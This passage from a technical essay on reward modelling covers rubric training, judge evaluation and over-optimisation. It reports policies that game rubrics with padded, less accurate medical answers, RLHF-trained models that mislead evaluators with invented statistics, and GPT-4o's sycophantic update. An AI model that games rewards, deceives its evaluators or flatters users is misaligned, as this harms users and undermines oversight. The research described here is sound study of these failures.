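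A newer method, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), almost closes the accuracy gap on these pairs, reaching 82.8% compared with 83.1% for human rubrics. Model-written criteria can therefore predict people's verdicts about as well as human-written ones. A developer who wants to know whether the criteria are the same has to compare the lists directly. Zhang and colleagues do this by counting how many of the experts' criteria also appear in a model's rubric.

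It is often simpler to ask people for their reasons when they give their verdicts. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain each grade. The experts repeatedly mentioned whether a rewrite preserved the meaning, kept the important names and dates, was specific enough and was well formed, so the researchers used these as the rubric's four criteria. Before training, the researchers checked the rubric's scores against expert grades they had held back.

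People can also be wrong about their reasons, or have none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same brief greeting 10, 50 and 100. A model asked to explain those ratings would probably still produce plausible criteria. Developers can test a proposed reason by changing only the feature it mentions. For example, if a rater still prefers a critique without its quotation, she probably did not choose it for the quotation.

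### Principles for a whole model

A criterion about one patient's bicarbonate is easy to apply but can't be used for other questions. AI companies therefore also publish principles for everything a model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI ranks instructions there by their source, from rules that no one using or building on the model can override to defaults that developers and users can change.

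The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more openly on judgement. It mostly explains the values Anthropic wants the model to have and the reasons for them, because rules can't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It still sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, where Anthropic thinks a mistake would be so serious that predictable behaviour matters more than flexibility.

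OpenAI's approach also leaves plenty to judgement. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that people should be able to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails still in place against real harm. No program can decide which restrictions are arbitrary. A ranking of instructions settles whose instruction takes priority when two conflict, but somebody still has to work out how each instruction applies in a case its author did not foresee. If McDowell is right about moral codes, adding rules will never remove the need for judgement.

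General principles can also be too vague to train on. When Gunjal and colleagues used the same short list of criteria for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", the policy did worse than one trained with criteria written for each prompt. The generic list missed what particular questions needed and how answers to them usually go wrong.

### Meeting the criteria without doing better work

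The main objection to rubrics is that they reward what their writers managed to list. A writer can easily list facts that a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for getting things right or leaving things out carried 8.6%.

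They then trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, and asked three leading models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. With the rubrics in front of them, the three preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They gave separate marks on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after rubric training |
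|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model had learned to write long answers that mentioned more of the listed points and made more false claims. The three models that compared the answers might share a bias towards short ones, but that would not fully explain why they also marked the trained model down for accuracy.

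Weak judges make the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the judge had newly begun to accept as met and measured how often all three leading models disagreed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and testing, which is a further reason to treat their 31% gain with caution.

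*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras, as answer B did with its calculation. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

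Over the whole medical test, training raised the model's score on the detailed HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer gets the key decision right. Gunjal and colleagues reported the first kind of score, and a gain on it doesn't rule out worse advice.

The researchers also edited the original model's answers to see what raised or lowered the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can run this test before any training, and doing so here would have revealed the problem.

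Rubric training does not always have this effect. When two other models compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the trained model in dialogue and, almost every time, in writing. In science, the two judges disagreed completely. The damage is clearest in medicine, where one omission can make an otherwise thorough answer dangerous, whereas a story can still be good despite a dull paragraph.

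### Attempts to repair rubrics

One fix is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. In the bicarbonate example, the formula, the calculation and the dose could form one group with a weight of 13, since a calculation is little use if it leads to a dangerous dose. Answer B then scores 0. Answer A scores 4/17, or 0.24, for its explanation, but gets no credit for the correct dose because it left out the calculation. The rubric's author has to decide which criteria belong together, and a bad grouping can lower the scores of good answers.

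*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a method of this kind that also cancels a group's credit if the answer commits a stated fault, such as delaying urgent care. The score for getting the key decision right rose from 26.0 to 36.8, and coverage of the detailed criteria improved too. But the model had scored 54.1 on key decisions before any rubric training, so most of the loss remained.

Other researchers change the list of criteria itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the policy's mistakes while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require.

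In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) proposed introducing the criteria gradually. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of the policy's answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In creative writing, training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

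They chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion alone, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Moving on at that point is meant to capture the benefit of each criterion before the policy starts to exploit it.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Human preferences are stronger evidence than model judges' verdicts, but the annotators did not compare the new method with ordinary rubric training. The only test of that comparison used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and the new method won 71.4% of the time.

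On HealthBench, the method improved on the original model by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on the same general criteria all at once and 13.5% for criteria written for each prompt. A general list can evidently work if its criteria are introduced in stages. The gain was 25.4% on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, the kind on which rubric training did badly in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But Motwani and colleagues had also trained on that part of HealthBench and drawn their list from its rubrics, so this was an easier test.

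People still have to write the criteria for this method, and if no criterion mentions a fault, it goes unpenalised at every stage. Such gaps are at least easier to find than the faults of an ordinary reward model. Because the criteria were in plain English, Mahmoud and colleagues could see that 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something. A developer who notices this can add criteria that penalise false claims and padding, then have people who haven't seen the criteria compare the new policy's answers with the old one's.

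## Checking a reward model when there is no answer key

Comparing a policy's answers from before and after training can expose a faulty reward model, but checking the reward model first can avoid a wasted training run. A developer could test a reward model for arithmetic on problems with known answers and count the mistakes. Philosophical critiques have no answer key, but a developer can still check whether the model's scores agree with expert marks left out of its training data, whether they stay steady when someone rewords or translates a critique, whether fluent but empty critiques get high scores, and whether the model works on new topics.

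### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an experiment from August 2026, applied several of these checks to one model. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate critiques from Cooper and colleagues' dataset. The judge works as a reward model, though it learned from marks rather than comparisons.

Judges of this kind usually write out their reasoning and then give a mark. The mark varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers have to average several. Training a model to reason better would also require examples of good human reasoning about each critique, which take far more work to produce than marks. The researchers avoided both problems by asking for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning. Before a language model outputs anything, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or symbol. The researchers read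 off the probabilities of the ten digits and took the average:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

If the model gives 6 a probability of 10%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating is 7.3. The same critique always gets the same rating.

The obvious way to train such a model is to push this average towards the expert's mark. But the model could then produce an average of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, as if a middling critique were either worthless or perfect. The researchers instead set a target for all ten probabilities, in the shape of a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on the expert's mark y:

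target for digit k ∝ e^(−(k − y)² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the curve. With y = 7 and σ = 1, the targets are about 40% for 7, 24% each for 6 and 8, and 5% each for 5 and 9. The loss is

loss = −(sum over all digits of target × log p)

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the targets. A near miss costs much less than a wild one, which is sensible because the expert's own mark is uncertain.

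The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained on each for three epochs, meaning three passes through the data. Error on the test critiques fell in all five splits, so a lucky division doesn't explain the improvement. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic. On the fourth split, the researchers also tried twelve epochs:

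| Error on split 4 | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run cut the English error by about half, even though it used only 262 training critiques instead of 343, so three epochs had evidently been too few.

### Measuring errors in ranking

The errors in the table are weighted pairwise ranking errors, a measure that Cooper and colleagues define in an appendix to their dataset paper. A model that reverses two critiques of the same text gets a penalty equal to the difference between their human marks. A tie costs half that difference, and the right order costs nothing. The penalties are averaged over all pairs of critiques of that text, and these averages are then averaged over all texts. Suppose people gave critiques A, B and C marks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a model gave them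 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7:

| Pair | Human difference | Model's ranking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | reversed | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.8 | tied | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.5 | correct | 0 |

The error is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or 0.233. The tie adds more to the error than the reversal does because people saw a much larger difference between A and C. Random guessing would average 0.267 on these critiques, so this model is barely better than chance. On the dataset as it stood in 2025, random marks had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model tested, had 0.080.

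More familiar measures can favor a model that avoids extreme marks. Suppose that all the human marks are 0 or 1 and a model is right about 80% of them. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but only 0.16 if it answers 0.17 or 0.83, even though it is right about the same critiques. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average mark of just over 0.3. That strategy does no better than guessing on the ranking measure.

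The ranking measure also has a weakness, because it ignores how far apart the model's marks are. Marks of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 for A, B and C would count as having no error, even if A were much better than C. Since a policy trains on the gaps as well as the order, a developer also needs to compare the marks themselves.

### Agreement with experts

Low error on unseen critiques shows that a model has learned something about the raters' marks that generalizes. It is less clear how low the error should be, because experts disagree with one another. Researchers often judge the error against how closely the experts agree.

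For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without knowing which system had produced each one. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 0.59. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for one of the experts. But if the experts make independent errors of similar size, a judge who knew the true quality of every idea would correlate with each of them at √0.57, or about 0.75. The model also agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another on soundness, which is arguably the dimension where a mistake matters most.

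Agreement between human experts can be an unreliable standard for judging a model when samples are small. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts and a model judged how well AI agents designed experiments. On individual pieces of work, the experts' marks correlated at 0.73 with each other but only at 0.41 and 0.54 with the model's, though the margins of error overlapped. For marks that compared whole models, the experts' correlation with each other was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.91, which is so wide that almost any judge would look acceptable by comparison.

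Agreement also depends on the question. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 14 questions about tendencies in legal thought. On the five questions where people agreed with one another most (76% to 81% of the time), models agreed with people 75% to 79% of the time. On the two where people agreed least (51% and 53%), models agreed with them 48% and 54% of the time. A developer who saw only the low figures might blame the model when the questions were unclear or had no settled answer.

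Extra model judges are a poor substitute for experts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that in at least five of seven test panels, every pair of judges agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with the reference labels. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so a unanimous verdict from several models may be little more reliable than a verdict from one.

### Rewording and translation

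A faithful paraphrase of a critique makes the same argument, so it should get about the same mark. The judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave paraphrased critiques marks extremely close to those it gave the originals, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. If it had merely memorised wording from the training critiques, that advantage should have shrunk.

However, the untrained model's marks were almost as stable, even though it ranked the critiques much worse. A judge that marked critiques only by length would also be stable if the paraphrases were about as long as the originals. The researchers acknowledge that their model could be relying on superficial cues that survive paraphrasing. For example, a paraphrased critique usually keeps the order of its points and any illustration it contains.

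Translation removes more of these cues because it replaces every word. Critiques generally got similar scores in English and Mandarin, but on two of the five splits the trained model ranked the Mandarin versions less accurately than the untrained model did. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early, since longer training greatly reduced the Mandarin error on split 4. But three epochs had already helped on that split, so the result doesn't show whether longer training would help on the two splits where three epochs made the rankings less accurate. Failures in Mandarin are also hard to interpret because a clumsy translation can damage the argument.

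A developer who suspects that stylistic cues remain can also change the argument while keeping the style. For example, the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument identifies an "ought" in the second premise. An editor could rewrite it to place the error in the first premise instead, in equally clear and confident prose. A judge that follows the argument should lower its score from near 1 to near 0, while one that relies on style would hardly change it.

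### Fluent but empty critiques

Language models can produce confident, well-organised critiques that refute nothing. On one test split, the researchers looked at 100 critiques that the expert had marked at 0.1 or below:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average mark, untrained | Marked 0.9 or more, untrained | Marked 0.9 or more, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
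| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Most of the gain from training came from weak critiques like these. Finding none in 58 is still compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which is high if a policy later writes thousands of critiques and keeps the ones that score well.

The untrained model may have mistaken fluency for quality, but the 29% figure probably makes it look worse than it is. Cooper and colleagues chose some of the model-written critiques because AI judges rated them highly or disagreed about them, so the test contained an unusually high share of critiques that fool judges. The researchers who trained the new judge think this effect was fairly weak, since nobody picked the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

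The fall in ranking error rules out the possibility that the judge passed this test just by lowering every score by the same amount, since that would leave the ranking unchanged. But a judge could improve on both measures by penalizing anything that sounded like a language model. It would avoid giving high scores to model-written junk, and it would rank critiques better because the model-written ones in the dataset are disproportionately weak. A developer can detect this by measuring the ranking error among model-written critiques alone, where a general penalty for their style wouldn't help.

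The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that without a reference to check against, nobody can tell a plausible invented step from a valid one by the text alone. This is true of invented quotations and experiments, but in many philosophical arguments a careful reader can find the bad step by thinking it through, as the raters did with Aunt Dahlia.

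### New topics

A judge that works on new critiques may still fail on a new subject. The dataset covers AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics, among other topics, so a developer could leave decision theory out of the training data and test on it. Low error would suggest that the judge had learned something general about arguments, though it would not guarantee low error in aesthetics. High error could mean that the judge had failed to generalize or that the raters apply different standards in different subjects. *InsightPro* used a modest version of this test by excluding from its expert comparison any domains used to develop the prompts.

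A model judging a critique has less need to generalise if people have already rated a few other critiques of the same text. To test how well models argue, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a text in the dataset. Another model then rates it, given the marking instructions and the existing critiques of that text with their human marks. They report that this produces fairly accurate ratings. A developer entering a new field could have experts rate a handful of critiques of each text and give these to the judge in the same way.

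### How well current models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues combine three tests in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. A model's marks for critiques make up 60% of the score. This part is the correlation that Epoch AI reports, so it isn't directly comparable with the ranking errors above. DTBench, whose decision theory questions have correct answers, makes up 20%. The remaining 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, one copy of a model might be asked for the probability that A is true, and another for the probability that A and B are both true, which should never be higher than the first.

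In August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. Since noise in the human marks limits even an ideal judge to about 85 on critiques, Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling of the index at

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and newer models have come out since August, so the best score is probably higher now. The combined score doesn't show the large difference between its parts. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, but even the best models were well below the ceiling on critiques and consistency.

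### Whether extra reasoning helps

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that extended thinking before answering barely helped models judge critiques. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ranking error of 0.086 with extended thinking and 0.090 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with it (0.112 versus 0.098). Most differences were small relative to the margins of error. The researchers' best guess was that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

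A newer result shows that some reasoning can be much better than none, but not whether extra thinking improves on a written analysis. In a small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning cut Opus 4.8's error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501, but the untrained Qwen model's by only 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997. Without reasoning, Opus 4.8 returned only a number, whereas the 2025 models without extended thinking could still write out an analysis before giving their marks. The 2025 finding may therefore still hold for models that already write out an analysis. The index can't settle this because every model on it ran at maximum effort.

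More reasoning does not always lead to better judgments. Claude Opus 4 analyzed the bad Aunt Dahlia critique step by step and still gave it a mark of 0.9. In that analysis, it noted that the first premise only describes a belief, but then accepted that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped judges when they had to check something explicitly, as in mathematics and code. Reasoning made little difference when the right choice was obvious, and sometimes did harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Judging a critique can involve both careful checking and deciding what is relevant, so reasoning could plausibly help with some critiques and hurt with others.

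### Verifiable and open-ended work

The gap between DTBench and the other parts of the index is consistent with the "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. There is similar evidence about judging arguments, which is a different skill from writing papers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, included a task in which models scored philosophical arguments. The models fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

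In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies that being worse at a task is different from improving slowly at it. Todd points to steady gains in how well models mark the critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, and calculates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. Todd accepts that conceptual reasoning may be one of the few areas where progress is slower than average.

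The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. On the index, at least, the gap should now narrow, because a model that already answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly has little room to improve. The narrowing would partly reflect how easy those questions have become. If models do match the experts in 2028, they will have matched the judgement of a particular group of raters, and the value of that result will depend on how good the raters' judgement is.

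### The judgement behind each test

All of these tests depend on someone's judgement being sound. Held-out marks can reveal a model's errors only where the raters were right. A paraphrase test works only if whoever checked the paraphrases could tell whether they preserved the argument, and a test with worthless critiques works only if the critiques really are worthless. Even ACCoRD relies on people, because models generated close to 14,000 consistency constraints for it, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved.

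The problem is worse when the same person's judgement shapes both the training data and the test data. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques in the dataset, so her marks dominate both. For example, if she overrates critiques that use vivid examples, a judge trained on her marks will learn to overrate them too, and will score well on the test for doing so. Cooper also rechecked the marks on which she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This is a good way to catch slips, but it can't catch mistakes she shares with the models, because they won't disagree about them. It may also make the models look slightly more accurate than they would against marks that hadn't been rechecked this way.

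Bringing in people who had no part in the original ratings makes such mistakes easier to find. A developer could ask philosophers with different training to mark fifty critiques without seeing the existing marks, and have someone else check the paraphrases. An error would then go unnoticed only if all these people shared it. Some errors probably are that common. If nearly all philosophers today overlook the same flaw in a popular argument, a reward model trained on their marks will fail to detect it too, and asking more philosophers will not reveal it.

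## Training against the learned reward and seeing when it fails

A reward model can pass all these checks and still fail once a policy trains against it. The checks use existing answers, but training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers that may be unlike any the judges saw.

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Imagine a reward model that scores 999 of every 1,000 critiques perfectly but gives its top mark to the other one, which cites an invented authority. A test on 300 critiques has a 74% chance of including no critique of this kind. The chance that best-of-n picks one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

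| Critiques per prompt | Chance of picking the bad kind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and its average error on ordinary critiques is tiny, so the risk comes from the amount of search.

Low average error therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), how well any method can choose among a model's answers depends on both the reward model's average squared error and coverage, which is roughly how often the starting model writes good answers. If one critique in ten is excellent, a small search will usually find one. If only one in 10,000 is, the search has to go through thousands, and each is another chance to pick a bad critique that the reward model overrates. The paper also proves that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result, and that a more pessimistic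 method can reach it by allowing for the reward model's uncertainty.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They used 90% of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

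The smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives a gold score of 0.8 at d = 1 and a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5. The score falls back to 0.8 at d = 4 and to 0 at d = 5, which is no better than the starting model. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

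Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons why an answer's score can differ from its true quality. One is noise. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but chance has probably also raised its score. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. This kind of noise makes quality rise less than the score, but can't make it fall. Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality breaks down. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after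 extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this second kind of failure explains most of the decline.

The same pattern appears in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length does not fully explain it.

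More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. For a simplified model in which true scores follow a normal distribution, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. The returns to data also diminish quickly. The logarithm of 600 is 6.4 and that of 300,000 is 12.6, so 500 times as many comparisons should raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

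Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. It fitted the peak gold scores closely, but for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a policy in training.

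In all these experiments, the researchers could find the peak because they had a second, trusted measure. A developer who trains a policy to write philosophical critiques has no such measure and has to rely on people's judgements, which are noisy. If judges compare 100 new critiques with 100 old ones and prefer the new ones 55% of the time, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the new critiques could easily be worse. With 400 comparisons, the margin is still about five points.

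### When the judges are wrong

The gold model in these experiments was right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because real judges sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Fresh judgements can correct a reward model whose scores depart from what the judges would say. But if the judges themselves approve of something they would reject after more thought, fresh judgements of the same kind teach the policy to exploit their mistakes more effectively.

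Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with people. They chose two tasks with known answers, so they could tell when their evaluators were wrong. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

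For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
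|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, so most of the extra approval was mistaken. The trained models invented statistics, quoted passages selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

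These numbers now look much less reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could only score arguments on how good they sounded. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

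They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. With the passages cut again and the other changes kept, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. These results are strong evidence against the original result for the general reward model, the only one of the three settings they retested. They did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe problem that could still have affected the results.

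The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that widely used training software often cuts long inputs. They also said they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable, because many raters do judge work they can't check, but it doesn't explain why the policy had to answer questions about text it had not seen. The original experiment shows what training can do when honest work is nearly impossible to produce or to recognise, but it is weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. It is closer to the situation of a rater who has two minutes for a long essay than to that of a rater with an hour to think about a short philosophical text, which the repaired experiment resembles more.

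Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in products that train on user feedback. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

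The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together had weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed, so the case is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment would be.

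The tests before release did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call".

A more accurate reward model would not have helped. The thumbs-up ratings were probably a fair record of what users liked at the time, so a chatbot trained against a better predictor of them would have learned to flatter better. The expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, although they couldn't quantify it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. The second change is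 probably more useful for faults that nobody has yet named, because tests for sycophancy won't detect them.

### What the safeguards cost

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty also discourages useful changes, and much of the divergence it permits can come from wording changes that don't affect quality. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

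The penalty is also weak against rare disasters, because divergence is an average. Suppose that a policy's answers are disastrous once in 10,000 times before training and once in 100 times afterwards, and that nothing else changes. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.9999) = 0.036

By comparison, best-of-10 sampling has a divergence of about 1.4. A developer who saw a divergence of 0.036 would think the policy had hardly changed, even though disasters had become a hundred times more common.

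Stopping early takes no extra computing, but the developer has to know when to stop. They can save a copy of the policy at regular intervals, have people compare the copies, and keep the last one judged an improvement. This takes hundreds of judgements for each copy, and stopping too soon loses real gains. The rule that Aouad and colleagues propose could help a developer adjust an earlier decision, since it lets a developer with ten times as many comparisons increase the allowed divergence by log 10, or about 2.3. The rule doesn't give a safe starting figure, because that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which is hard to measure.

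An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines by taking either the average or the lowest. If each of five models had an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad critique, the chance of all five overrating it would be 1 in 100,000. But the five models learn from the same comparisons, so if the raters liked flattery, all five will reward it. The developer also has to compute five scores for every answer instead of one, and taking the lowest can give a good answer too low a score just because it is unusual.

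Fresh judgements deal with the problem more directly. After some training, people compare the policy's latest answers, the developer refits the reward model, and training continues. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add

β × d × log k

to the gold score, if α and β stay the same in every round. The second round then adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

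Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but most gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest, but it means processing more data each round. Over four equal rounds, the developer processes ten batches of comparisons instead of four. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the details may differ for large models.

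*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers need to both limit drift and change the reward, because less optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a repaired reward can still fail under enough optimisation. That seems right, and the two remedies are even more limited when the judges make mistakes, since neither gives them more time or better information.

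### Quantilizers

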